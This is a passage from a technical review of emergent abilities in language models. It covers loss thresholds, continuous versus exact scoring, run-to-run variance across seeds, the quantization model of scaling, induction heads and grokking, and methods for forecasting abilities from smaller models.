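where f rises as L falls. For a fixed amount of training data, the loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no model can get below and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting L equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability appears:

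N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

So a threshold in loss produces a threshold in size, as in the 2022 curves. The size threshold differs between model families because a family with more training data reaches the same loss with fewer parameters.

This definition does not require a jump. The function f can start at zero and rise gradually, as the scores on the four tests did once the loss was below 2.2. The result is therefore stronger evidence of unpredictability than of sharpness, because the flat part of the curve does not show where it will end.

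### Why continuous metrics did not remove the threshold

Du and colleagues knew of the argument that right-or-wrong scoring creates such patterns, so they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model gives to the correct choice, averaged over all questions. With four options, a model that knows nothing will average 0.25. The other was the Brier score in its full form, which adds up the squared errors over all the options:

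Brier score = average over questions of Σ (probability given to the option − 1 if it is correct, 0 if not)²

Accuracy and the probability of the correct choice began to improve only when the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, which looks like evidence of gradual learning.

Du and colleagues argue that an improvement in the Brier score, where lower is better, isn't by itself evidence of knowledge, because the score also improves when a model becomes less overconfident. On four-option questions, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 1² + 1² = 2 on the rest, so it averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, though it is no better at picking out the right answer. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and the models didn't get there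 until they reached the loss threshold. Du and colleagues therefore conclude that continuous metrics do not remove the threshold.

Du and colleagues also re-examined the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues had drawn for LaMDA. The values were so low that Du and colleagues suspect Schaeffer's team divided each score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 with two options and about 0.19 with four, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing.

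I find the argument about the Brier score convincing, but a model at chance on MMLU may still know some of the answers.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each. With the usual format, in which the model sees four options and answers with a letter, the models averaged 25.9%. When they left out the letters and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, the same models averaged 37.5%. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. At around 800 billion tokens, its score on the lettered version jumped on both accuracy and a continuous metric, and from then on it did better with letters than without.

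So the threshold on MMLU probably depends partly on when a model learns to match an answer to its letter. This can't fully explain the thresholds on all four tests, because GSM8K has no lettered answers. Du and colleagues think difficulty matters more, and point to RACE, a reading test with a similar format to MMLU but easier questions, on which scores rose from the start.

### How far equal loss means equal ability

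Later work supports loss as an axis, but mostly for models that share their training data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. The relation between a model's general loss and its loss on correct test answers depended heavily on the training data, but little on the model's size, optimiser settings or even architecture. This supports Du and colleagues less than it seems to, because a model's loss on correct answers can fall without its answers getting better. One of the model families followed the predicted curve on a science test without ever beating chance.

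*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) comes closer to testing the threshold itself, though only on a toy task of recalling number sequences. Larger models learned to recall after fewer training examples, but models of all sizes did so at about the same loss.

The clearest exceptions come from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* that among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token reasoned better. Increasing the total number of experts kept lowering the loss, but past some point accuracy on GSM8K stopped improving and sometimes fell. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also reports that some models with similar pre-training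 loss differed in accuracy on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task.

Loss is therefore a good basis for comparing models within one family but a risky one across families. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 2.2 depends on the text and tokenizer they used, so it has no general meaning.

### Hundreds of runs of the same model

Comparing models at equal loss doesn't account for random variation between training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues, measures this variation directly by training small models hundreds of times.

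Their main task was addition. The researchers trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, to see whether they had learned a method that also works on longer numbers. To make this feasible, the models wrote their answers from the last digit to the first, and the prompts included markers to help them line up the digits. The researchers varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer, and trained each size of model with 200 random seeds.

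The smallest models all failed. At many of the larger sizes, the scores were bimodal, forming one cluster of runs that could add the longer numbers and another of runs that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, more runs landed in the high cluster. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually.

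A simple example with invented numbers shows what this does to a scaling curve. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed run 0%, and that the chance of success is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. With many runs per size, the average scores would be 18%, 45% and 72%, a straight line. With one run per size, the researcher gets one of these:

| What the three runs show | Probability |
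|---|---|
| A jump from 0% to 90%, at the medium or the large size | 64% |
| A flat line at 0% | 8% |
| A flat line at 90% | 8% |
| A curve that falls somewhere | 20% |

The most likely result is an apparent jump that is due only to chance. About one researcher in twelve would see a flat line at zero and might conclude that models of this kind can't do the task.

In a second task, Zhao and colleagues trained models to count from one number to another, then tested them on sequences longer than any in their training. Across model sizes, one seed gave a curve with a sharp jump, and another gave a nearly straight rise. Runs at different sizes are not related just because they share a seed number, so each curve was in effect a series of independent draws.

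Counting also produced a dip, with average accuracy first falling and then rising as the models got wider. The average among successful runs rose throughout, so the dip came from a lower chance of success. This might explain some of the cases Wei raised, in which larger models do worse before they do better. Exact scoring can't explain those cases.

### Checking whether the two clusters come from the scoring

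Exact scoring could split one cluster of runs into two. If three runs get each digit right 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, they will get about 1%, 67% and 96% of 40-digit answers right. Modest differences in per-digit accuracy would become large differences in score, with many runs scoring near 0% or 100%.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous metric. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any digit, then averaged these losses over all the sums. They used the highest loss because errors are rare and an average over all digits would hide them. The runs still formed two clusters. This is good evidence that the successful models differed from the failed ones in more than their scores, although using the highest loss probably makes the gap look wider than averaging over digits would.

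### The smallest model that can succeed

Successful runs first appeared suddenly, when the models reached three layers or, in the experiment on width, two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs succeed only at a larger size. A researcher with one run per size will usually find this larger size and may mistake it for the minimum.

That mistake matters when ruling out an ability in small models, because one failed run is weak evidence that a model of that size can't learn it. If a model has a 20% chance of learning a skill in each training run, it takes 14 runs to bring the probability that all of them fail below 5%. If the chance is 5%, it takes 59.

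Some differences between models remain large under a continuous metric, which complicates Schaeffer and colleagues' account of emergence. The size at which an ability seems to appear may also not be the size that makes it possible, which complicates the 2022 account.

### Multiple-choice questions and grammar

Training a useful language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained Alibaba model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the parameters in its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture they tested.

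| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Result across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs scored close to 0% |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All runs scored around 25% or above |

A score near 0% is much worse than guessing, because these models failed to answer in the required format. The two clusters therefore mainly separate runs that had relearned the format from runs that hadn't, and many of the "successful" ones showed little knowledge of the subjects. The difference in ability is real but much smaller than the benchmark's name suggests.

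The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy. For the 10% mixture, Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from any distribution with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. The training loss, by contrast, had a single smooth peak across 80 runs. This counts against the view that equal loss means equal ability, at least near a threshold, where one run can have the ability while another with a similar loss lacks it.

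A larger version of the model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored around 25% or above in every run with the 10% mixture. This fits the idea that success becomes more likely with size, but the larger model also went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so the difference may not be due to size alone.

A third experiment shows that a failed run may have learned something systematic. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English does, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the first rule gives a correct question. With three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70%. With six layers, the models were more consistent from sentence to sentence, and most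 scored 100% while some scored 0%.

### Whether larger models vary as much

These experiments used small models trained on artificial tasks, or a finished model with some of its layers reset. A model with reset layers starts with most of what it had already learned, so retraining it isn't the same as training from scratch. The evidence from complete training runs on ordinary text is mixed.

In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 such runs of Pythia, a family of open models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, and the only two outliers had sudden spikes in their loss during training. But runs with similar accuracy often answered individual questions differently. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two runs of the same size typically scored about 0.5.

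Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined single skills in the same 50 runs. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat a string of numbers from earlier in the prompt, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned this skill earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply, which the researchers attribute to changes in attention. They tested simple skills, mostly with one prompt each, but the result suggests that the two studies are compatible, because a benchmark that mixes many skills can be stable even if chance determines when a model learns each one.

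There is less evidence from models with more than a billion parameters, and it is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when only the starting values varied. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. The ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained also had similar scores on most tests.

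These results don't show whether MMLU scores would split into two clusters in large models trained from scratch. The ten 7-billion-parameter models were all still at chance on the lettered version, as they would be before a threshold whether or not their scores later split. A better test would train ten 13-billion-parameter models to around 800 billion tokens, where the single run of that size jumped. This would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, roughly a third more than Du and colleagues used for their largest model, which is expensive but possible. Repeating a frontier model's training ten times would be much less feasible, and for abilities that first appear at that scale, there are too few runs to tell a real threshold from a lucky seed.

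## Why a skill can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly

A model's total loss can fall smoothly while a single skill appears suddenly, because each skill is a tiny part of what the loss averages over. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) models the smooth curve mathematically as a huge number of sudden gains at different times, and derives a scaling law from this model.

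### A smooth curve made of small jumps

Michaud and colleagues assume that what a network must learn comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum may be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and at any moment the network either has it or lacks it. They also assume that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that usefulness follows a power law. If k is a quantum's rank, the share of predictions that need it is

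p_k ∝ k^−(α+1), with α > 0

Suppose that each prediction needs one quantum, and that its loss is b if the network lacks the quantum and a if the network has it. A network with the n most common quanta still pays the extra b − a whenever it needs one of the others:

loss = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

The sum in brackets is the tail of a power law. It is roughly the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−α/α. So the loss above its floor is proportional to n^−α.

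For example, suppose that α = 1, so that p_k = 0.61/k² (the 0.61 makes the shares add up to 1), and that a missing skill adds one unit of loss.

| Skills learned (n) | Share of predictions that need the nth skill | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61% | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 0.00061 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth. When the network learns the hundredth skill, the loss on predictions that need it falls by a full unit. But only about one prediction in 16,000 needs that skill, so the total loss hardly changes.

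If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can learn is proportional to its number of parameters, so the scaling law for model size keeps the exponent α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that the network must see a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. The nth skill occurs about D × p_n times in D examples, so the rarest skill the network can learn is the one for which D × p_n = τ. The number of skills learned, n, is therefore proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). With α = 1, learning ten times as many skills takes ten times as many parameters and a hundred times as much data, because the last skills are a hundred times rarer.

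The exponent for training steps is also α/(α+1) if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that this inverse relation makes sense only for stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method. If the number of learned skills instead grows in proportion to training time, the exponent is α. So the frequencies alone don't determine how fast the loss falls during training.

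Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input was a string of 100 random bits plus a marker for the subtask, and the network had to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions was odd or even (a parity problem). Subtask frequencies followed a power law, so some subtasks were much more common than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, usually earlier for the more common subtasks, while the total loss fell smoothly. The pattern was similar when they varied the amount of data or, less cleanly, the size of the network. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but the researchers had built the separate skills into the data.

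The results were less clear on ordinary text. Over about 10 million tokens, the average loss of the Pythia models fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, so a model with ten times as many parameters had a loss about 17% lower. For some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, but for most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta. That may be right, but a theory that attributes sudden drops to one quantum and gradual ones to many can fit almost any curve. They concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth, and that some sudden drops could be noise, since they had only one run per size.

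The theory also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on the shape of these curves. A loss exponent of 0.083 implies that skill frequencies fall as a power of rank, with an exponent of about 1.08. To estimate the frequencies, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and grouped those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which the model had to continue a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24. The researchers consider this close enough to the prediction because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, but many other predictions would also have fit within that range.

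### Tasks that need several skills at once

The quantization model treats skills as independent, so a skill can come late only because it is rare. But a task may also come late because it needs several skills, and the model lacks one of them. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, give a simple formula for this. If a task needs n skills, and the model has a probability p of learning each missing one at every training step, then the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

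P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 1%, this gives:

| Training steps | One skill | All of ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 24% |
| 300 | 95% | 60% |
| 500 | 99% | 94% |

Okawa and colleagues say that the curve gets sharper as the number of skills grows, which is true on a logarithmic time axis. On an ordinary axis, the rise from 10% to 90% is slower, taking about 220 steps for one skill and about 300 for all ten. The extra skills add a long flat start. The curve shows probabilities, however, and within a single run the task becomes possible as soon as the model learns the last missing skill.

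Okawa and colleagues tested the idea by training diffusion models, which generate images, on pictures of red or blue, large or small circles and triangles, leaving out some combinations. After about 20 passes through the data, the models could produce combinations that differed from the closest training example in one property. A small blue triangle, which differed in two, took about 40 passes. Colour was the last property the models learned to control, which delayed their success on the new combinations. Part of the suddenness came from the scoring, though, because the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the right shape, colour and size. When they added them instead, progress looked smooth.

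Arora and Goyal (2023) apply similar reasoning to model size in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They divide a model's loss into an unavoidable part, which makes up most of it, and an avoidable part, which reflects misunderstanding. Take the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader knows who "they" are, but a model that is split evenly between the two groups has an avoidable loss of 0.69 when asked who feared violence. Under a scaling law, total loss can therefore fall slightly while the avoidable part falls by a lot. Arora and Goyal estimate that the avoidable part halves each time model size and data both grow tenfold.

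Arora and Goyal assume that understanding a passage takes several skills drawn at random, and that a model's errors on questions about the passage track its avoidable loss. If so, after a tenfold increase in scale, the model is at least as good at pairs of skills as the smaller model was at single skills. After another tenfold increase, it is as good at groups of four. There are far more such groups than any training text could contain, so the model must be combining skills it learned separately. This theory gives no reason to expect a jump. They think most abilities improve gradually with scale, and prefer the term "slow emergence".

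Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine the two kinds of explanation. In their theory, the time a network takes to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by how often the skill is needed. The theory makes two predictions that they could check on parity problems.

First, a network should learn equally difficult skills in order of frequency, with the most frequent first. On 64 such tasks it mostly did, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and the time the network took to learn it. The total loss took about 23 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task.

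Second, the loss on a task that needs two skills should fall in two steps, one for each skill. In one experiment, the answer was 0 if two parities were both 1, and otherwise 1. A network that can compute only one of the parities can determine the answer when that parity is 0, but not when it is 1, because the answer then depends on the other parity. Its loss should stop falling at half its starting value. On a task that the researchers followed in detail, the loss paused almost exactly there, and fell again when the network learned the other parity. This is better evidence than a jump alone, because the theory predicted the height of the step.

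But a network doesn't always build a complex skill from simpler ones. When the harder tasks were only slightly more common than the easier ones they depended on, the network learned the easier ones first. When the harder tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them first, apparently by a direct route. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) analyses a related case in deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network, where learning a single fact that links others can suddenly make many new inferences possible.

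### The order in which language models learn

The parity problems are very different from ordinary text. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the same order in real language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 saved copies of each model and recorded when its accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold.

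The composite task emerged no earlier than either of its two components in 54 of 76 cases (71%). It emerged before one of them in 19 cases and before both in three. If the three tasks emerged in random order, the composite would come last only a third of the time, so the pattern isn't just chance.

It is still weak evidence that models need the components first, because a composite would tend to cross the threshold later anyway. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. The composite would cross an 80% threshold later than its components, even if there were nothing extra to learn. The 22 exceptions are more surprising. Some of the models may have learned those composites directly, as Minniti and colleagues' networks did when the harder tasks were common.

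The order was also similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even between models trained on different data. But the similarity dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a given share of each model's own best score.

Researchers who choose tasks in advance can find jumps only on those tasks. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require choosing tasks first. It splits the change in each training example's loss according to the directions in which the parameters moved, then groups examples whose loss changed similarly along the same direction.

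They tested the method on a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, the groups corresponded to the positions of digits in the answer. Splitting the loss by direction also revealed a group of examples that needed carrying. So even the loss on a single example can hide a separate skill, and partial credit for correct digits tends to miss carrying. The method can't by itself prove that the model learned the skill suddenly, because it dates a breakthrough to the point where the loss curve bends most sharply, and a gradual curve has such a point too.

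### Induction heads and grokking

The best-known jump in the training of language models involves a pair of attention heads. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. A head in an early layer adds information to each token about the token before it, so "Potter" is marked as following "Harry". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, can then use the second "Harry" to find the token marked this way and predict "Potter". Together, the two heads can continue any repeated sequence, including one that wasn't in the training data.

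*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study of how induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues measured how much earlier text in the prompt helped 34 models predict later text. In every model with more than one layer, this benefit rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 units of loss per token. Induction heads formed at the same time. A one-layer model can't form them, because the second head needs the output of the first. This fits the idea that a task becomes possible when its last component forms.

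Grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on new examples, also became well known in 2022, through work by Power and colleagues on small networks that learn modular arithmetic. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025), this accuracy suddenly rose from the level of guessing to nearly 100%, many passes through the data after the networks had fitted their training examples.

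Abrupt learning and grokking, which are both easy to confuse with the jumps in language models, differ in what happens to the training loss. In abrupt learning, as Baherwani and colleagues define it, the training loss stays flat for a long time and then drops. In grokking, performance on new examples improves suddenly, long after the training loss has fallen.

Abrupt learning is a better comparison than grokking for most large language models. Grokking requires a period when the model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, which usually happens when it has seen a small set of examples many times. Arora and Goyal point out that large models often see each piece of text only once or a few times, and that their loss on new text ends up almost the same as on the training text. Delayed generalisation across the whole training set is therefore unlikely, although it could still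 happen with text that is repeated often.

### Bringing a skill out early

Olsson and colleagues found that two things changed at the same time, which doesn't show that one caused the other. Baherwani and colleagues went further by transferring part of a later model into an earlier one. They used the 50 Pythia runs described above and studied four simple skills:

- repeating a string of numbers from earlier in the prompt;
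- completing a word after seeing it once, such as "attention" from its first part;
- continuing a numbered list;
- working out who receives something in a sentence about John and Mary.

Each run has 154 saved checkpoints: one before training, one at each power of two up to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A skill counted as emerged once the model gave the correct next token a higher probability than any other. To avoid testing every checkpoint, the researchers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval containing the change. This works only if a model keeps the skill after gaining it, and they checked that this held.

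The probability of the correct token, which is continuous, also rose steeply between two neighbouring checkpoints, so the all-or-nothing cutoff can't explain the jump. But those checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so "sudden" here means within about 2 billion of Pythia's 300 billion training tokens. The rise might look gradual with more frequent checkpoints.

The researchers then compared the first checkpoint with the skill to the one before it. An attention head's pattern determines how much weight each token gives to each earlier token, and its values determine what information the token takes from them. Baherwani and colleagues used activation patching on the patterns alone. For each head in turn, they replaced its pattern in the earlier checkpoint with its pattern from the later one on the same prompt. They measured how much this changed the probability of the correct token and picked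 the 16 heads with the largest effect. They excluded heads that were only learning to give more weight to the first token, which is common in transformers and has little to do with the task.

Patching these attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the difference in performance. Patching single heads had less effect than patching groups. To repeat a string, for instance, the model needed both a head that attended to the previous token and a head that found the token to copy. The earlier checkpoint's values and later layers were unchanged, so it could evidently do the rest of the task already, and its main weakness was that its heads attended to the wrong positions.

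This is strong evidence that attention patterns were the bottleneck at that moment. But it brings the skill forward by only one checkpoint, and the later model's patterns might not help a much earlier model that also lacks other components. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to demonstrate the result, which probably makes the effect look larger.

The same model also often learned to handle different prompts for the same skill at different times. In the largest models, the sets of 16 heads for two copying prompts overlapped by only 23% on average, though that is nearly five times what chance would give. So models don't seem to learn copying as a single unit, which the simplest version of the quantization model would require them to do. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a method once and then learn, at various later times,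 when to apply it.

### Why models are slow to find where to look

Ordinary language has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task that has one. In the linear-map task, a model receives 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits whose positions stay fixed throughout training, so the model must learn which three positions matter for each one.

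Parity is hard to learn because a partly correct solution predicts no better than guessing. If a head attends to only two of the three relevant bits, the third still flips the answer half the time. The loss therefore barely changes as the model gets closer to the full solution.

In a one-layer transformer, the total loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps, with the model learning one output bit in each step. In one step the researchers examined closely, two heads that had spread their attention over nearly all the positions simultaneously narrowed it to the right ones. When the researchers pushed the heads towards the correct positions from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The model had spent nearly all the time finding the right input bits, because computing their parity was easy.

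With 16 input bits, models had the most trouble with patterns that depended on about half of the positions, rather than with sparse patterns, which pick out only a few of the available tokens. The number of possible patterns may explain this. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all of them. Longer inputs make the problem much harder, since there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 positions out of 32. With 32 input bits, models almost never made progress within 10,000 steps unless the pattern involved just one position or all of them.

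Longer inputs delayed learning even when the pattern was simple. In another task, the model received successive rows of coloured cells, where each cell's colour depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With longer rows, the loss stayed flat for longer, and with 512 cells per row no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers again steered attention to the right cells, the flat period shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

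These tasks also suggest why larger models might learn such skills earlier. Adding attention heads helped on both tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues think this is because each head searches separately, so more heads have a better chance of finding the pattern. But adding layers made models worse at the linear-map task, and models with 8 or 12 layers couldn't learn it in 10,000 steps. MLP-Mixer, a network that learns fixed connections between positions, learned it about ten times faster than a transformer. So the difficulty depends partly on how transformers work, and another design might not show the same jump.

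The comparison with language has limits, because the right positions are the same every time in both artificial tasks, whereas an induction head has to find a position that depends on the text. The Pythia models were also small, and the skills were simple.

### Jumps during training and jumps with size

Most of this evidence concerns changes during training, including the formation of induction heads, grokking, the two-step fall in loss on parity problems, and the patching experiment. Evidence about model size is more limited. It comes mainly from two findings: Michaud and colleagues saw the loss on some tokens drop at one model size, and the larger Pythia models learned earlier and more reliably.

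A skill that appears suddenly during training doesn't necessarily appear suddenly as model size increases. Suppose a small model abruptly learns a skill after 200,000 steps, a medium one after 100,000 and a large one after 50,000. If a developer stops training at 143,000 steps, only the small model fails, so the scaling curve seems to have a threshold between small and medium. Stopping at 80,000 steps moves the threshold to between medium and large, and stopping at 250,000 removes it. The moment of learning also varies between random seeds, so the share of successful runs can rise gradually with size even if the skill appears suddenly in every run.

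A threshold in model size also doesn't imply a jump during training. One-layer models can't form induction heads however long they train, but we can't infer from this whether a two-layer model will form them quickly or slowly. In the simplified linear networks described in *Position* (2025), each skill follows an S-shaped curve over training time because of how the parameters grow. A skill depends on the amount of data only because the training set must contain at least one example of it, and on size only because the network must have room for it. Training time, data and size can therefore produce similar curves for different reasons.

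To find out whether an ability really jumps with size, researchers would need several training runs at each of many closely spaced model sizes, and each run would have to last long enough for the ability to appear even if it develops late. The Pythia runs only partly meet this standard because they cover five sizes and all stop at the same step.

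## Whether a new ability can be forecast from smaller models

The direct way to test whether an ability is unpredictable is to try to forecast it. Forecasting is easiest when the small models can already do the task a little, and hard when all the available models seem to lack the ability, which is the case the 2022 definition describes.

### Why near-zero scores give nothing to extrapolate

Forecasters often assume that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

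accuracy = σ(s × (C − m)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of C at which a model gets half the questions right, and s is the steepness. Compare two invented curves, a steep one with s = 3 and m = 22, and a gentle one with s = 1.5 and m = 24:

| Training FLOPs | Steep curve | Gentle curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.25% | 0.25% |
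| 10²¹ | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| 10²² | 50% | 4.7% |
| 10²³ | 95% | 18% |

A researcher with 250 test questions and no models above 10²⁰ FLOPs couldn't tell these curves apart. On either curve, the largest of those models would score zero more than half the time, and the smaller ones would usually score zero too. The researcher could still fit a curve to such data, but its forecast for 10²³ FLOPs would depend on one or two lucky answers. Researchers have therefore looked for other measurements that distinguish between weak models.

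### Counting rare successes

Low accuracy doesn't show up on a small test set, and good questions for a larger one are scarce. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had models answer the same questions many times. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until one or two are correct, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. If the only correct answer comes on the 20,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is 0.005%. They capped attempts at about 100,000 per question.

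Hu and colleagues then assumed, much as in the argument about exact scoring, that the success rate is exp(−c·N^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line, which is easy to extend:

log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α log N

One study used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the results of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the forecast was 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%. The paper emphasises this result, but it was the best of four forecasts, and the others missed by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% of the true value. The forecasts also didn't extrapolate very far, because the large model used only about two and a half times as much compute as the largest one in the fit.

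The straight line failed on a set of BIG-Bench tasks with unusual patterns. On five of the eight tasks, success accelerated relative to the formula. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within the limit, which left gaps in the data.

The fact that a task needs several steps can't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula, the whole task improves more slowly over time relative to the line, because the hardest step increasingly determines the result. They suggest that a model may have several internal methods for the same task. A crude method may work best in small models, while a better one improves faster with size and eventually overtakes it. If so, the small models' results reflect only the crude method, and a forecast based on them will be too low. Curves based on this idea fit the data well, but the researchers drew them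 after seeing the results and didn't look for the methods inside the models.

PassUntil is also expensive when success is rare, and it doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing often succeeds.

### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, changed the models instead. They fine-tuned weak models on examples of a task and found that accuracy began to rise at a higher pre-training loss, which means in less capable models. More examples moved the threshold further. They described this with two formulas:

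score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's pre-training loss, E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The other letters are fitted constants. To forecast the threshold without fine-tuning, the researchers set D to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

Researchers fitted forecasting formulas to saved copies of OpenLLaMA's 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the forecast loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They also left out the later copies to measure how far ahead the method worked: 4.3 times the compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, and about twice on tests of common sense and grammar.

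A tolerance of 0.1 in loss can allow for a large difference in model size. In a separate example, Snell and colleagues forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve the programming problems in a test called APPS at a loss 0.15 below that of its 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many. Meta never released such a model, so nobody can check the forecast.

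Snell and colleagues acknowledge that a fourfold range is far short of the thousandfold range over which OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's results. But the smaller models could already do those tasks. The researchers don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that more pre-training would bring about, or it may only bring out an ability that is already there.

### Why a better loss may not mean a better score

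Even when small models beat chance, it can be hard to predict larger models' scores from theirs. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied one reason by tracing step by step how multiple-choice scores are calculated, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

A model assigns a probability to everything it might write next, and a multiple-choice test compares the probability of the correct answer with those of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer 0.02 and each wrong option 0.01, so it gets the question right. A larger model has learned what sort of answer fits, and gives the correct answer 0.04 but one wrong option 0.05. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer twice the probability that the small model did.

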